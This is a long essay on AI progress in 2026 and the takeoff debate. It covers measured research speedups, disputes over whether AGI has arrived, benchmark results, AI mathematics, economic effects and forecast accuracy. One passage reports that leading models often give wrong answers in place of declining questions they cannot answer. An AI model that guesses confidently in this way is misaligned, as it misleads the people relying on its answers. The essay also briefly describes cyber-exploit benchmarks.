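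Small surveys have further problems. METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by a fourfold gain or how seriously it had conducted the survey behind that figure. He still thinks careful surveys of AI companies' staff are among the best ways to measure these gains, especially for models that outsiders can't use.

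Speeding up each person's work also doesn't speed up a company's progress by the same factor. Under Tadepalli's formula, 12 times the labour makes methods improve only about 3.9 times as fast if research computing stays fixed. If methods and training computing had each supplied half of earlier progress, models would then improve about 2.5 times as fast overall. An honest answer of 12 therefore contradicts a measured acceleration of about two less than it seems to.

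Experiments can measure the speedup without relying on people's opinions. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its earlier Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task and an easily measured goal, and it compared two AIs rather than AI with no AI. But it suggests that newer models were still adding a good deal to what researchers could do.

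### Can AI do the research itself?

AI does best where it can test its ideas quickly against a score. On one of Anthropic's optimisation tasks, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up. Anthropic says a skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of about fourfold.

Anthropic has also tried Claude on work that is closer to ordinary research and much less well defined than making a script run faster. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of the company's account, Claude completed an open-ended AI safety project in April 2026, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and revising its approach without human instruction at each step. But one completed project doesn't show how often Claude would succeed.

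The NeurIPS study that Salvaggio described is less encouraging because its agents could do the engineering but couldn't decide what evidence would answer the research question.

METR found a similar division of labour at Anthropic. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of the acceleration METR attributes to AI therefore comes from people using it to carry out more of their own ideas.

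### What would each side have expected?

Gradualists expect AI to speed up research well before it can do all of it, so a doubling of its speed while people still choose the experiments fits their view. Christiano thought in 2021 that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people didn't use AI for AI research and then one day started. Instead, people have handed over more of the work with each generation of models. The change still came faster than some careful observers expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

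The strongest form of the jump view predicts that AI will hardly help with its own improvement until just before AGI. A figure of 1.9 is evidence against that prediction if AGI is still some way off, but 1.1, the lowest of METR's estimates, would be very weak evidence. People who expect AGI within months could see the same acceleration as the start of the jump.

There could also be a threshold further on. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to keep adding computing power for research. If progress depends on that computing power, it can speed up only about as fast as the company can add more, and one year of doubled progress can't show whether better AI could make up for a shortage.

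These results do little to weaken Byrnes's argument that AGI will come from a different kind of algorithm than LLMs. METR measured how fast LLMs were improving at well-specified tasks. LLMs could improve at those tasks ten times as fast and still lack whatever he thinks is missing.

Tests of research judgement give better evidence of whether AI is missing an ability. If models keep improving at every task with a clear score but still can't tell which experiments are worth running, people will have to keep choosing them. Research could then speed up abruptly if a new method supplied that judgement all at once. If each new model instead chooses experiments a little better than the last, researchers can hand over those decisions a few at a time, as they have done with writing code.

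## Are today's systems still below human level, or has AGI arrived?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The remark appears in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a blog that seems to be bot-written.

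OpenAI claimed less than some headlines suggested. It didn't officially call Astra AGI, although Brockman said he personally thought "we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). When reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The contract was an earlier agreement with Microsoft (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Brockman left people to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, then ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

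Brockman had once predicted that AGI would arrive in a single big moment, but now thought it had arrived in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). In August, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had suggested that society might already have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). Altman had made a similar suggestion on another podcast, and Windows Central quotes him as admitting that "we never defined" AGI. None of this is strong evidence that AGI came gradually, or that it came at all, because it's easy to cross an undefined threshold without noticing.

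### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, an AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in 2023 that AGI had arrived. They pointed out that LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Agüera y Arcas now defends the idea by separating how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything.

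Agüera y Arcas thinks predicting the next word is a special kind of task because it requires more than grammar. To predict what follows "the glass fell off the table and", a model must have learned something about glass. He suggests that a system that masters language also gains a much broader ability. Some people who lose their speech after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he argues that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in an LLM.

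A commentary in *Nature* reached the same conclusion in early 2026 with a stricter test. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes its two criteria: breadth, or ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, or doing well in those areas, beyond "superficial engagement". The commentary uses clear cases of general intelligence to decide how much breadth and depth is enough. It applies the standard we use for people, who don't have to be perfect or better than everyone else to count as generally intelligent.

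On either definition, AGI came before superintelligence, and the version that arrived in 2023 would have done poorly as an employee. That contradicts the idea that the first AGI must be far above humans. But Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that LLMs covered wide areas shallowly, and he never claimed that such generality would transform the world overnight. He and Byrnes can accept everything Agüera y Arcas says about LLMs and still reserve the term AGI for something else.

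### The case against

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objects to the *Nature* commentary's reliance on functionalism, the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that engineers design LLMs to produce the signs functionalists look for, so those signs prove nothing. An LLM that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but he thinks it fails to do so where it matters in practice, for instance by not valuing truth.

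Salvaggio makes an exception for code, because code either runs or doesn't. The same exception covers proofs that a computer can check, which are correct whether or not anybody finds them persuasive. His objection is stronger for advice and comfort, where a reader can easily mistake fluent language for understanding. The objection has little bearing on whether AGI will arrive suddenly, because a machine without thoughts could still replace a workforce if it behaved in the right way.

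Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, makes the more practical objection that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power for simple questions. He thinks it would read far less than a person and still learn and reason much better. LLMs do learn from far more text than people do, but people would fail Bach's test too, since it requires learning much better than they do.

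Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. That may be true of his own work, but not in general. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the number to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186, according to OpenAI.

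### A test that fell in four months

The ARC Prize Foundation runs tests meant to measure the gap between AI and AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into puzzle games that people can solve, without telling it the rules or the goal.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games, in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declines to call it AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

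Astra made fewer moves but still used a lot of resources. By the foundation's estimate, the electricity a human brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, while Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000. This comparison favors people because it leaves out the cost of their wages and upbringing, but it gives some support to Bach's point about efficiency.

Scores rose very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put OpenAI's best model at 0.43% in May 2026. A simple calculation shows how gradual progress, rather than a zero-to-one transition, could produce the same scores. The foundation says the games require exploring, working out how the game behaves, identifying a goal, and planning. If an AI must succeed at all four, and each is equally hard, its score is its success rate at one of them raised to the fourth power.

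| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Success rate at each of the four that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | 89% |

The last column is only an illustration, because the real scoring is more complicated. But it shows how a 150-fold rise in a score could come from skills that improved less than fourfold, though the rise still took only four months.

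Some of the earlier weakness also came from the setup. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% scandalous for a model so good at open mathematical problems. OpenAI was puzzled too, and found that its scores tripled with two settings that retained the model's reasoning and condensed long sessions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that with those settings Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Sol's apparent inability to learn was therefore partly an inability to remember. The setup still mattered in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the special setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

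Other measures hardly moved in September, when scores on the puzzle games jumped. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised LLMs, was particularly interested in how Astra turned each game into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he feels vindicated. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". If he is right about what Astra was doing, an ability he thought LLMs needed arrived in an ordinary product release, and AGI did not immediately follow.

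### Which disagreements are about facts?

Much of the argument in September was about which definition of AGI to use. The table lists the main definitions and how AI measured up to each by December 2026.

| What AGI requires | Has AI done it? | What people still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, by 2023 | Whether this deserves the name |
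| Human-like breadth and depth (*Nature* commentary) | Arguably | How much depth is enough |
| Being generally smarter than humans (OpenAI) | Brockman thinks so | What "generally" means for such uneven abilities |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not shown | A fact that people could measure |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Only in small games | Whether it extends beyond them |
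| Founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue, unaided (Byrnes) | No | When, if ever, LLMs could |

People could agree on every test result and still disagree about the first two rows. The row on economic work is different, because researchers could give AI a representative sample of jobs and compare its results with people's. OpenAI's GDPval test attempts something like this, but OpenAI reported no GDPval score for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

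Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to search for the right definition of AGI, because none would make it a useful milestone. If we define AGI by what a system can do in tests, knowing that a system has reached it isn't enough to predict the effects on the world, because those depend on how people adopt the system. If we define it by its effects on the world, we can recognise it only after those effects have occurred. Either way, an announcement that AGI has arrived wouldn't help governments and companies decide what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first explosion was unmistakable.

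When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, no contract, law or emergency plan came into force as a result, which is consistent with their argument. But if Astra isn't AGI, its release can't show that AGI would be a non-event.

OpenAI did act on a more specific threshold. Before the release, it determined that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, at which a system can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety tests and withheld the most advanced of these abilities from ordinary customers. So thresholds can matter a lot when they describe something a system can do to people. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the label AGI than against thresholds in general.

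### How long can AI work by itself?

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, gives the clearest measurement of AI's growing independence. METR tracks each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

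At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year. If models can do 27-hour tasks today, they could in a year do tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR has moved to new and harder tasks, so the 27-hour figure and the earlier one-hour figure come from different tests.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, a 27-hour horizon means it would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Real mistakes aren't spread so evenly, and a model that notices its own errors would do better. Skilled people fail at some of METR's tasks too. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the people it tested.

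The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that METR can check, and AI is well suited to such tasks. METR finds that models are also improving at work that is harder to score, but it doesn't give a comparable time horizon for that work.

Byrnes's test is founding a company. A founder who works 2,000 hours a year for five years puts in 10,000 hours, about 370 times as long as METR's 27-hour tasks. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach that length in about two and a half years. Byrnes would expect the trend to fail before then, because in his view running a company requires people to keep working out unfamiliar things, and a long programming task mostly doesn't.

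His test has only one passing mark, so AI could improve for years without changing the result. A graded version, with a mark at each of the ten doublings between $1 million and $1 billion in yearly revenue, would be more informative. If progress is gradual, AIs should run many small companies unaided before one runs a giant. If they still fail to run even a small shop by themselves as their time horizons reach months, that would support Byrnes. The law complicates this test, because somebody has to sign contracts and answer for the company, and a regulator could insist that this be a person.

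### Mathematics

AI is furthest ahead of people in mathematics. In 88 hours, OpenAI's agents solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Their computer-checked proof, which Live Science describes in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If all of the roughly 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

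The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof with no outside force, also with extensive help from AI. The dispute matters for comparing AI with humans because finding an approach is often the hardest part of a proof, and the agents may have had a head start.

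A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, also appeared that month. Byrnes had once used such a proof as an example of an insight that the prospect of fame and a million dollars couldn't produce.

A single famous result could reflect a lucky choice of problem, so a broad trial is more informative. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with one prompt each. The company published solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. That rate is better than it sounds because people had left these problems unsolved, and no human mathematician could get through a list that long.

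*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In a wider list of 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those by humans over the past decade. Many people had assumed that AI mainly searches for counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs.

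Twenty-five Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accept in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI can now solve major problems, but they say that solutions were only ever a proxy for understanding. On their view, AI is ahead of people at one part of a mathematician's job. There is much less evidence that it can do other parts, such as choosing the questions and building the theories that make the answers intelligible.

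### Where AI still does badly

Astra did much worse on professional work than in mathematics. It scored 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. Its AutomationBench score was still more than twice Sol's 18.1%.

High scores can also overstate how well a model handles new material. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether an AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws that came to light between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%, though some of the drop may be because the new flaws were harder. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the testing.

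Leading models also still guess at questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These large differences between similar systems suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train and set up their models, and isn't an unavoidable fault of LLMs. A model with a lower rate may still answer fewer questions correctly.

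The failure to learn from experience, which Patel stressed in 2025, looks more fundamental. OpenAI's remedy is better note-taking in its programming tool, where Astra can write down details as it works and search earlier parts of a long session instead of relying on a summary that it has condensed several times.

Patel suggested measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and ARC-AGI-3 is a small version of that test, using puzzle games. Astra learned the games from scratch in fewer moves than most people needed, so LLMs can learn new things within a session. But a person who has played a hundred such games plays the next one better, and six months in a job changes how someone approaches all of the work. Nobody has shown that notes can improve an AI in this way, though a large enough collection of good notes might come close.

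### Does "subhuman" still describe these systems?

"Subhuman" is out of date as a description of AI's individual abilities. Astra can beat specialists at well-defined problems in mathematics and security, and it works faster than any person could. But AI is still subhuman as a replacement for a whole worker. Most jobs include some tasks that last for months, have no clear measure of success and depend on what the worker learned last month, and an employer can't yet hand all of that to an AI without supervising it.

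Someone who expects a jump can say that the last systems before AGI should look like today's. Tyre expected that if AGI still required a missing insight, LLMs would become superhuman in various fields but remain incapable of open-ended discovery. The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is hard to square with that description but doesn't quite contradict it, because people supplied nearly all the questions. The claim that these systems matter little compared with AGI is harder to defend, because one of them was dangerous enough that its own developer held parts of it back.

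Gradualists can argue that the weaknesses are disappearing one at a time. Within a few months, AI systems went from nearly hopeless at unfamiliar games to better than most people, and the length of the tasks they can complete keeps doubling. This is a good case if the remaining weaknesses are also separate. But if months-long projects, judgement about vague goals and learning on the job all depend on one missing ability, progress on other weaknesses would be little help in predicting when systems will gain it.

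The unevenness is also a problem for gradualists who expect the first AGI to be like an ordinary colleague. While AI's weak areas delay AGI, it keeps improving in mathematics, programming and security, where it already beats most experts, so the first AGI would be much better than an ordinary colleague in those fields.

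## How much have AI systems changed the economy, and whose forecasts does that fit?

In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano made nearly opposite forecasts of what the economy would look like on the way to AGI. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay close to its trend until a superintelligence abruptly ended it, because output, he said, "wants to stay on a track". Christiano expected large, visible changes first, with fast-growing AI revenues, soaring company valuations and shortages of whatever goes into chips.

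A third forecast comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI's transformative effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)", which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies as the essay's central claim. They reason that invention, innovation and diffusion each have their own delays. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, making a new LLM is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor count most advances in generative AI so far as invention.

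### What AI companies earn

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This revenue equals about 0.3% of US output, though some of it comes from customers abroad.

The growth in AI revenue is more striking than the total. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. These rising rates could mean that companies were growing faster, or that the fastest-growing companies made up more of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10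 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Anthropic did speed up for a while, tripling its revenue in the first three months of 2026, but Todd doubted that it could find enough computing power to continue at that rate.

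Christiano's revenue forecast was much too cautious. If Codex had earned $10 million in 2022 and then doubled every year, as he roughly guessed, it would earn $160 million in 2026. Programming tools would beat that figure if they supplied only about 0.16% of that $100 billion. But he was right that revenue would pass through the stages in between. Yudkowsky was right about which kind of product to watch. He said in 2021 that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would bet on something lightly regulated, such as programming tools.

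Revenue of $100 billion doesn't contradict Yudkowsky either, since he thought AI companions alone might become an industry of that size within ten years. He did object to a later stage of Christiano's forecast, in which AI companies probably earn trillions before the most powerful systems arrive, saying it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Revenue would reach $1 trillion in about two years at its 2024 growth rate, or in a little over one year at the rate of early 2026.

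### Building AI and using it

The US spends about 2.5% of its GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centres and the equipment that fills them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would be bigger than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

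Spending on this scale and some of its side effects fit Christiano's forecast better than Yudkowsky's. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that data centres have pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that AI's effects on prices have been large enough to raise headline inflation. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of the US stock market since ChatGPT came out. But these figures measure investors' expectations of AI, which could be wrong, rather than what people have produced with it.

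The AI spending boom has raised US GDP less than its share of recent growth suggests. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Furman cautioned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere in the economy might have made up about half of the difference.

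In November 2026, Furman estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. This isn't directly comparable with the 92%, which is a share of six months' growth rather than a change in the level of GDP. His estimate is so small mainly because much of the spending goes on imports. If a company buys $100 million of servers and $75 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, the national accounts add $100 million of investment and subtract $75 million of imports, so GDP rises by $25 million. Spending on data centres has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra goes abroad, which leaves about 0.3%. His full calculation uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, which also allows for higher interest rates, and gives nearly the same answer.

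Adding the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%, because people whose shares have gained value spend more. That extra spending could disappear without AI getting any worse. In Furman's simulation, if the construction boom ended and the AI stocks lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

Furman deliberately leaves out any gain from people using AI at work. He believes such a gain has begun, but says its signs are "debatable and not large" and hard to see.

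### Are people producing more with it?

US output per hour of work rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, which is fast by recent standards. But output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment or use what they have more intensively. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the San Francisco Fed that removes both effects, and by that measure productivity grew by just 0.07%. One year of this data is noisy, but if AI were already helping the whole economy get much more from the same people and machines, the gain should appear in this measure.

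Furman guessed in a July interview for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026) that AI had added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that he found no AI miracle in the figures. The Federal Reserve paper also casts doubt on AI's role in the recent rise in productivity growth, most of which began before generative AI spread.

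Evidence on jobs is mixed. Carollo and colleagues find small effects overall, with some evidence of effects on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Furman sees disruption among young workers and in particular industries, but not beyond them. Mihov sees no substantial effect yet, and suspects that technology companies that blame AI for layoffs simply hired too many people during and after the pandemic.

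These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose workers under 25 hold 5% of the jobs in an occupation, and employers cut those jobs by a fifth because AI does the beginners' tasks. Total employment in the occupation falls by only 1%, which an ordinary change in the economy could hide. The cause is harder to work out, because software companies were among the heaviest users of AI and were also correcting for earlier overhiring.

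Radiology is the favourite example of people who expect slow change. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Mihov argues that radiologists with AI can read far more scans, so hospitals want more of them. But this effect lasts only while the job still needs a person. If AI could do the whole job, hospitals could order more scans without hiring anyone, so the rise in hiring so far is poor evidence of what would happen then.

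### Why a small effect on GDP doesn't decide it

Most companies aren't using AI much, regardless of what it can do. Furman divides them into three groups. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Others are less productive for now because they pay people to experiment with it and have gained little so far. The largest group has barely begun to use it. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because productivity dips before it rises.

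When AI raises productivity at some companies and lowers it at others, the average can hide a large effect. In a made-up example, if 10% of companies become 10% more productive, 20% become 3% less productive and the rest don't change, average productivity rises by only 0.4%. If every company eventually gained 10% over ten years, productivity growth would be about one percentage point higher in each of those years. Furman forecasts a similar increase, from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, rather than the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

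Todd's figures support the same conclusion. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If those tasks took 5.7% of working time and AI halved the time they took, people would save less than 3% of their working time. Even an AI that did the tasks instantly could save no more than 5.7%, so at that level of use, the total time saved is a poor measure of how capable the AI is.

Output figures also miss some of what AI does. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Later studies found large gains to households from online shopping and good home connections. GDP can miss such gains because it mostly counts what people pay. Someone who gets a free answer from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200 may be better off, but measured output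 falls by $200 unless they spend the money on something else. National accounts also generally value a company's own research at what it costs, so if AI doubles the results from the same budget, as may be happening inside AI companies, GDP doesn't change until somebody sells something better.

The three forecasts are hard to judge mainly because none came with a firm date for AGI. Yudkowsky expected output to be near its trend in 2026, as did Narayanan and Kapoor, and Christiano would expect the same if AGI were still ten years off. Output near trend counts against Christiano's growth forecast only if AGI is close, which he now thinks is quite possible.

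Slow adoption doesn't establish that AI is an ordinary technology either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree that people shouldn't read too much into a few months of news. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they suggest that readers who accepted their thesis because of GPT-5's disappointing release might not quite understand it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model isn't evidence against the thesis, which depends on how fast organisations change, and organisations have had only four years with ChatGPT and its successors.

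### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano did record forecasts on one question that has since been settled, which was whether AI would be able to win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students get six hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, Christiano gave his own estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

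AI did it in 2025, the last of those years. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI announced a gold-level result in July from an experimental LLM. The model worked under the students' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Google DeepMind's system also reached gold level, scoring 35 out of 42. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

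Christiano had worked out beforehand how much credit each outcome should earn. Yudkowsky had given AI's win twice the probability (16% against 8%), so he gained one bit, meaning that someone who had trusted them equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome wasn't much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano later called it reasonable not to update much, since neither had thought carefully about the question. Yudkowsky had also thought AI would probably fail.

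The result bears on takeoff because Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That is a change in odds from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. He reasoned that an early win would show that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on gradual increases in model size.

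The way OpenAI won makes that reasoning less convincing. The company said it hadn't used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". A general-purpose model that gets better at mathematics along with everything else looks more like Christiano's usual picture, though with faster progress. Yudkowsky could reply that it also looks like his picture, in which one technique applies to whole fields at once.

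Before AI reached gold, a Google DeepMind system had reached the silver standard in 2024, though its developers had built it specially for mathematics. Christiano had thought a silver or bronze medal much more likely than gold, and had said that winning either wouldn't change his mind. Even a steadily improving system will cross the threshold for a medal in some particular year. Christiano also noted that there was almost no earlier trend to break and that few people had been spending money on theorem proving, so the outcome is weak evidence for or against his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields.

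### Wrong about speed, or wrong about a jump?

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everybody had expected too little, as Christiano had. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI researchers did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it on both tests in the table.

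| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion annualised by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
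| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters, including Todd) | Not yet |

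A forecast can be far too low even when progress is steady, so low forecasts alone don't show that the jump view is right. One reason, which Todd explains, is that on a steady exponential curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score doubles every six months, from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. Somebody who sees the first two results and expects another two points each time will predict 12% at the end. That is less than a fifth of the actual score, even though every result lies on the original curve.

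A discontinuity would instead put one system years ahead of the trend. We can only tell these cases apart by looking at the results in between. On FrontierMath, the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, well above Todd's forecast for a year later, so there were signs of faster progress than he expected before the 94% score in September 2026.

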